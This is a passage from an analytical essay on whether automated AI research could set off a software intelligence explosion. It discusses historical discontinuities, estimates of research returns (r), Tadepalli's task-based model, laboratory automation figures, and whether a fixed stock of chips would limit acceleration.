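Trends in old technologies can't reveal whether the algorithm Byrnes has in mind exists, because that depends on the laws of nature, as one reader argues in the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. But trends can still show how often discoveries of any kind lead to jumps. AI Impacts called that rate extremely low when it had confirmed only about five cases. After finding ten large, robust ones, Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

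Nuclear weapons are probably the closest historical parallel to Byrnes's scenario. They depended on a newly discovered effect, and Grace notes that by the time scientists recognised the possibility, it was already worth a huge effort to pursue. But the first ones cost about $23 billion to build, in 2018 dollars, while Byrnes expects a few dozen person-years of work to be enough.

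## Could automated research make algorithms improve abruptly?

Byrnes's scenario depends on someone finding a new kind of algorithm. Progress could also become very fast without any great discovery, if AI systems took over the work of AI researchers. They would find ordinary improvements that make AI systems cheaper to run or better at research, and the improved systems would find the next improvements sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays the same, so all of the acceleration comes from better software.

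The easiest improvements tend to come first, and later ones take more work. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. This makes an explosion less certain than I. J. Good thought when he wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### How the loop speeds up or fizzles out

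Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, two researchers take three months to finish the first and four researchers take four and a half months to finish the second, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up, and the first three doublings take two months, a month and a half, and just over a month.

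The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is efficiency and E is cumulative effort, then

A ∝ E^r

Doubling A requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency also means twice as many researchers. The time a doubling takes is the effort it needs divided by the size of the workforce, which gives

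time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1, if the first doubling takes 30 days. Ten doublings are a gain of about 1,000-fold.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
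| 0.83 | 1.15 | 108 days | 617 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 20 days | 247 days |
| 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.6 days | 104 days |

When r is just above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first, with nothing like a jump. At r = 1.07, efficiency has to double about 15 times, a rise of about 40,000-fold, before the pace of progress doubles.

The 30 days is an assumption about how fast research would go once AI systems did all of it, and it doesn't follow from r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months and guess that automation might cut this to a month or two. They reason that the chips needed to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might be much less productive than this suggests.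 If they need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

So the pace could rise sharply when automation is complete, even if the loop later slows down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, five doublings take about 300 days. That 32-fold gain would take about three years at 3× a year, or a year and a half at 10×.

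A jump of ten years' progress, the smallest that AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity, would take almost 16 doublings if the earlier rate was 3× a year. Under the formula, these would take about 347 days when r is 1.07 and 107 days when r is 1.89. But in the faster case, the sixteenth doubling would take only about five hours, and it is hard to believe that anyone could design, train and install a new AI system that quickly.

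Toby Ord develops this objection in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). For any r above 1, the formula predicts that efficiency becomes infinite by a definite date. Ord shows that this requires the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, to shrink rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, efficiency could still grow faster than any exponential, but it would remain finite at every date. He expects a period of accelerating growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

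Eth and Davidson had also considered training time, and they expected it to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need no long training run.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed the loop with AI systems doing all the research, so the estimates of r come from research by humans. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

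r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Tadepalli compares his estimate with those of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Eth and Davidson.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
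| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is partly a judgement. They started from estimates for separate fields, which ran from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. They also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general, which came to about 4 because the median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. They then allowed for gains that the efficiency figures leave out, such as better prompting and new abilities.

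The estimates for language models depend heavily on the disputed rate of progress. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew by about 2.4× a year. At that growth rate, progress of 1.6× a year gives an r of about 0.5, 3× gives 1.3 and 10× gives 2.7. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says that replacing the older 3× with his own guess of 10× should raise the estimates "several-fold". By the formula, it would only about double them, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Even the chess figure, if it applied to language models, would then be well above 1.

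Ho also gives a reason to lower the estimates. The formula attributes all of the progress to research effort, but some of it may have come from using existing inventions to train ever larger models. Those gains would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli calculates that without the scale-dependent gains, the MIT team's total for 2012 to 2023 falls to a 2.6-fold improvement. With the same growth in staff, r would then be about 0.1.

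This subtraction removes too much, because it includes what the Transformer contributed at small scale. A fairer figure is the 155-fold gain that Forethought calculated for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP from 2012 to 2025. It gives an r of about 0.45, still far below 1. Both results combine a decade of efficiency data with staff growth since late 2022, so they are too low if research staff grew more slowly before then. The underlying experiments also left out gains from better data and post-training, which may depend less on larger training runs.

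### Why efficiency is not enough

Using a single r means assuming that research can simply be added up. Tadepalli objects that enough weak researchers would then be as good as one great one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks. AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, and humans have to do the rest. He calls this share capability. Efficiency is how much work AI systems produce per unit of compute on the tasks they can do. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage on another.

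Suppose efficiency rises without limit while α stays the same. The human tasks then hold everything back, and research output can never exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is what the human researchers could produce alone, and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise output at most 6-fold if AI systems could do half the tasks. If they could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold.

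If α rises while efficiency stays constant, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so they provide less AI labour for each one. Total output then can't exceed what the human researchers and the existing AI workforce could produce together. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and whichever improves more slowly sets the long-run pace.

Each of the two has its own returns, which must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses a gain of about 2.5× a year, slightly more than the growth in staff of about 2.4× a year, so the return is 1.07. Reducing that return by only about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion in his model.

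Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then uses the time people need for the tasks in METR's collection to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45.

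The inputs to that result are weak. The 60% comes from a curve fitted to just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli included every task longer than one hour, the same method gave about 30%, which would reduce the return to about 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of σ. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the return would be about 1.35. Either change alone leaves the return above 1, but together they would reduce it to about 0.5.

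Tadepalli allowed for such uncertainties by drawing values for his six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, which is poor, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of draws.

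The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

Small choices of method can therefore reverse the result. If Tadepalli had used only the falling cost of running models, instead of averaging four estimates, his estimate of the efficiency return would have been 1.36, whereas counting compute for experiments as a research input alongside staff would have made it 0.80.

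The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. Its main omission is the compute they would need to test ideas and train the next model, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either task would stop an explosion. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates also leave this question open.

Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, AI systems never take over every task, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

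### What the laboratories have measured

Current measurements offer a way to check whether the loop has started. In one test, Anthropic has its models make training code run faster. They achieved a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026. This is remarkable progress, but on a narrow kind of work that can be scored automatically.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that such gains may do little for AI research as a whole because, as with faster number formats, the parts that don't improve soon use nearly all of the compute. If code of this kind used half of a project's compute, making it 52 times as fast would only about halve the total. The chip's limits also cap such gains, so AI systems could cause a spurt of progress that ends when they have used up the easy improvements.

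Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research that AI systems do. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

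Even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about 2.2-fold if the 26% is substituted for α in Tadepalli's formula, although the two are not the same quantity. It is therefore not surprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Figures for individual workers are often higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2× in a METR survey of technical workers, and of roughly 4× in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people can misjudge their own productivity, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many useful discoveries. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024. If AI systems had already made research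 several times faster overall, the index would probably have accelerated again.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* partly to turn such figures into a test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. This depends on three links, whose strengths multiply:

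- how much extra research effort improves algorithms, which is r
- how much better algorithms improve AI models
- how much better models increase research effort

For the loop to sustain itself, the product of the two links must be above 1. For the first link, Cunningham and his co-authors assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. For the second, they use Epoch AI's index, which rises by one point for roughly every 15% gain in efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains that engineers report, they estimate that a one-point rise has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of what the loop needs.

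At nine per cent per point, research productivity more than triples each year if the index rises by 14 points a year. But the economists are measuring whether the loop could continue without outside help, and growing staff and chip purchases now provide a lot of that help.

Their conclusion is about as fragile as Tadepalli's. If efficiency improves by 10× a year instead of 3×, and nothing else changes, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current estimate. However, OpenAI later said, in July 2026, that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that total research effort is growing faster than 3× a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The economists left their figure unchanged because nobody outside OpenAI knows how small the share was at the start.

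They also think the 9% has been rising, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence about next year. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They discuss several possible bottlenecks, including data and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also stay within AI research. The economists distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Models could become extremely good at optimising code while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

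### Would a fixed stock of chips stop it?

One argument for an explosion is that most estimates of r exceed 1 even though they count only gains in efficiency and leave out new abilities, which have probably done more to make AI useful. Eth and Davidson add that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. A huge AI workforce could also check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect software to reach its limits soon after AI matches human researchers, since training such a system will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. In practice, companies would also keep buying chips, which would make acceleration easier.

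The case against an explosion is that every estimate of r comes from a period when compute was growing fast. Researchers could look for the easiest improvements at each new scale before moving on to the next. With the scale fixed, they would have to keep searching where others had already looked, and returns might fall much faster than before. Running experiments with less compute would not help much if researchers used the compute they saved to build larger models and then needed larger experiments to improve them. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

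This argument is persuasive for architectures like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of the training run, but less so for data and post-training. Ho suggests AI systems might produce an explosion just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning, although the benefits of better data could depend on scale too. He doubts many large improvements are available at today's scale, because researchers would probably have found them already. But he concedes that a vast number of very capable AI researchers might find what people have missed.

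Ho thinks automated research would certainly speed up progress, but he leans against an explosion because he expects a shortage of compute to hold it back. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within one year. That would equal five years of progress at his estimate of the current rate, or more than ten years at 3× a year.
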